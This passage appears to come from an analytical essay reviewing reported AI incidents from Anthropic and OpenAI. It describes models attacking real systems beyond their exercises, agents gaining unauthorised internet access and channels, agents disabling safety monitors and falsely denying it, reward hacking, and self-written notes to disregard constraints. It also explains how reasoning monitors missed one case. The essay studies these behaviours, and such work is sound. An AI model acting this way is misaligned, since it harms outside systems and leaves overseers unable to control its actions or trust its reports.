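Anthropic tested this by showing separate copies of Mythos 5 the information the original model had received, one piece at a time. The copies judged that 79% of it came from real systems, but the original model had clearly acknowledged this in only about 1% of its steps. The researchers also replayed parts of the run with stronger evidence that the internet was real. At one point in the run, the model said its target might be real in 88% of replays with this evidence, up from about 11%, but it took the harmful step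 about as often as before. It stopped attacking by that route only when told unambiguously that the target was on the public internet, and in 22% of replays it then looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

Mythos 5's stated belief that it was in a simulation therefore does not fully explain what it did. An observer also would not have predicted its actions from the goal of solving exercises while avoiding real harm. "Solve the exercise" is a better predictor, but it does not explain the differences between the models. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and usually said that it had permission to attack. In replays, a notice that access was forbidden reduced the share in which it interacted with the target from about 69% to 23%, and a direct note from the operator reduced it to zero. The interactions mostly consisted of reading pages without changing anything.

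These experiments also bear on Nanda's hope that an overriding rule would restrain models. When the researchers reminded Mythos 5 which systems it was allowed to touch, it stopped in 90% of replays if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% if it had taken three more turns since then. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect". A rule in the prompt may therefore become much less effective during a long task, even if the model obeys it at first.

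OpenAI's most serious case, which became public in July 2026, involved several models working together. According to OpenAI, they communicated through unauthorised channels, gained internet access and entered the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during cybersecurity tests. OpenAI attributed this partly to reward hacking and persistence at tasks that seemed impossible. It had observed a related problem in a model designed to work alone for very long periods. The blogger thezvi interprets this as an effect of training: a model that had learned not to give up kept trying when it reached the limits of its permitted environment.

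### Agents that weakened monitoring

OpenAI disclosed more incidents in October. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that four of them involved financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two as critical, but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) describes two later cases that are closer to what instrumental convergence predicts, because the agents interfered with systems meant to detect misbehaviour. A researcher had told one agent not to post messages in the workplace chat while searching it, and the agent used this as a reason to suppress safety alerts. A user had asked the other to copy part of an existing program. It removed a monitor that the original did not have, even though another agent had told it never to disable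 the monitor, and then denied having done so.

An agent might disable its monitor because it is scheming, or as a side effect of following instructions too literally. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that OpenAI has not determined whether the cause was overzealous instruction-following or a tendency to evade monitoring. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes the first possibility as "benign" over-persistence. The agent's false denial is harder to explain this way, because it could have finished the job and told the truth. But agents also misreport ordinary work, so a lie about a monitor does not by itself show that an agent cares about monitors in particular.

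OpenAI plans to compare the agents' behaviour in paired tests, replay the incidents many times from the same point and examine the models' internal activity. A paired test might ask an agent to copy a program that lacks both a safety monitor and an unrelated feature of the same size. If the agent removed both equally often, that would suggest it was taking the instruction too literally. If it removed the monitor more often, that would be evidence of a tendency to evade monitoring, although we would still have to find out what purpose the evasion served.

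### Task persistence and lasting goals

Most of these incidents fit *task persistence*, in which a model keeps trying to finish its current task even when the only remaining ways to do so are forbidden. A goal that carries over from one task to the next could also lead a model to gather resources or escape control. But the two explanations imply different behaviour when the task ends, when the model can give up, and when a step would not help with the task.

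Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercise in its four incidents. One model quit when it was allowed to, and another tried to quit. The first, an internal research model, had moved on to other organisations' systems after its intended target went offline. The researchers replayed the run from the moment it lost the target, changing the instructions only to let the model end the task without penalty if a fault had made it impossible. The model ended the task within four turns every time. In another incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own task impossible and tried to end it. The command failed because of a fault in the test software, and the model tried seven more times before the session ended, while also attacking outside systems.

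A model that wanted outside access for some further purpose would have had little reason to quit. These results also count against attributing to the models the goal of solving the exercise at any cost, because a model with that goal would not have quit either. The two models behaved more like workers who did not think they were allowed to stop. A reward-seeker might do the same if it expected neither a reward nor a penalty for quitting.

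Task persistence does not explain at least one of OpenAI's cases. *OpenAI discloses six new AI misalignment incidents of 'rogue' behaviour* (Martin, 2026) describes an unreleased model whose notes to itself included instructions to disregard its constraints. OpenAI found 27 such notes. In one, the model described itself as free of the roles that bind other chatbots and under no obligation to be subservient. It is hard to see how such notes would have helped with any ordinary task.

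The wording resembles messages that people have long used to persuade chatbots to drop their restrictions, so the model may have been reproducing text like this from its training. In that case, it adopted a persona rather than working out that independence would serve some goal. But notes that a model rereads could make a passing persona last. To find out whether they did, researchers would need to test whether the model acted on the notes in unrelated tasks and whether it protected them from deletion.

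The known incidents may also misrepresent how often models have lasting goals, because a model hiding such a goal would try to avoid leaving evidence. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue that predates the October cases, lists 25 incidents in which an agent both exceeded its task and deceived someone about it. The agent did not effectively disable monitoring or erase the records in any of them. Agents may rarely try to do this, or people may rarely notice when they succeed.

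After finding its fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and found no other incidents as severe. That is good evidence about one kind of misbehaviour, but such a search cannot find a goal that a model has not yet acted on. Monitoring a model's written reasoning also has limits. When Anthropic tested new monitors of this kind on the original incidents, they missed the one involving Mythos 5 because the model's reasoning led them to treat its targets as simulated.
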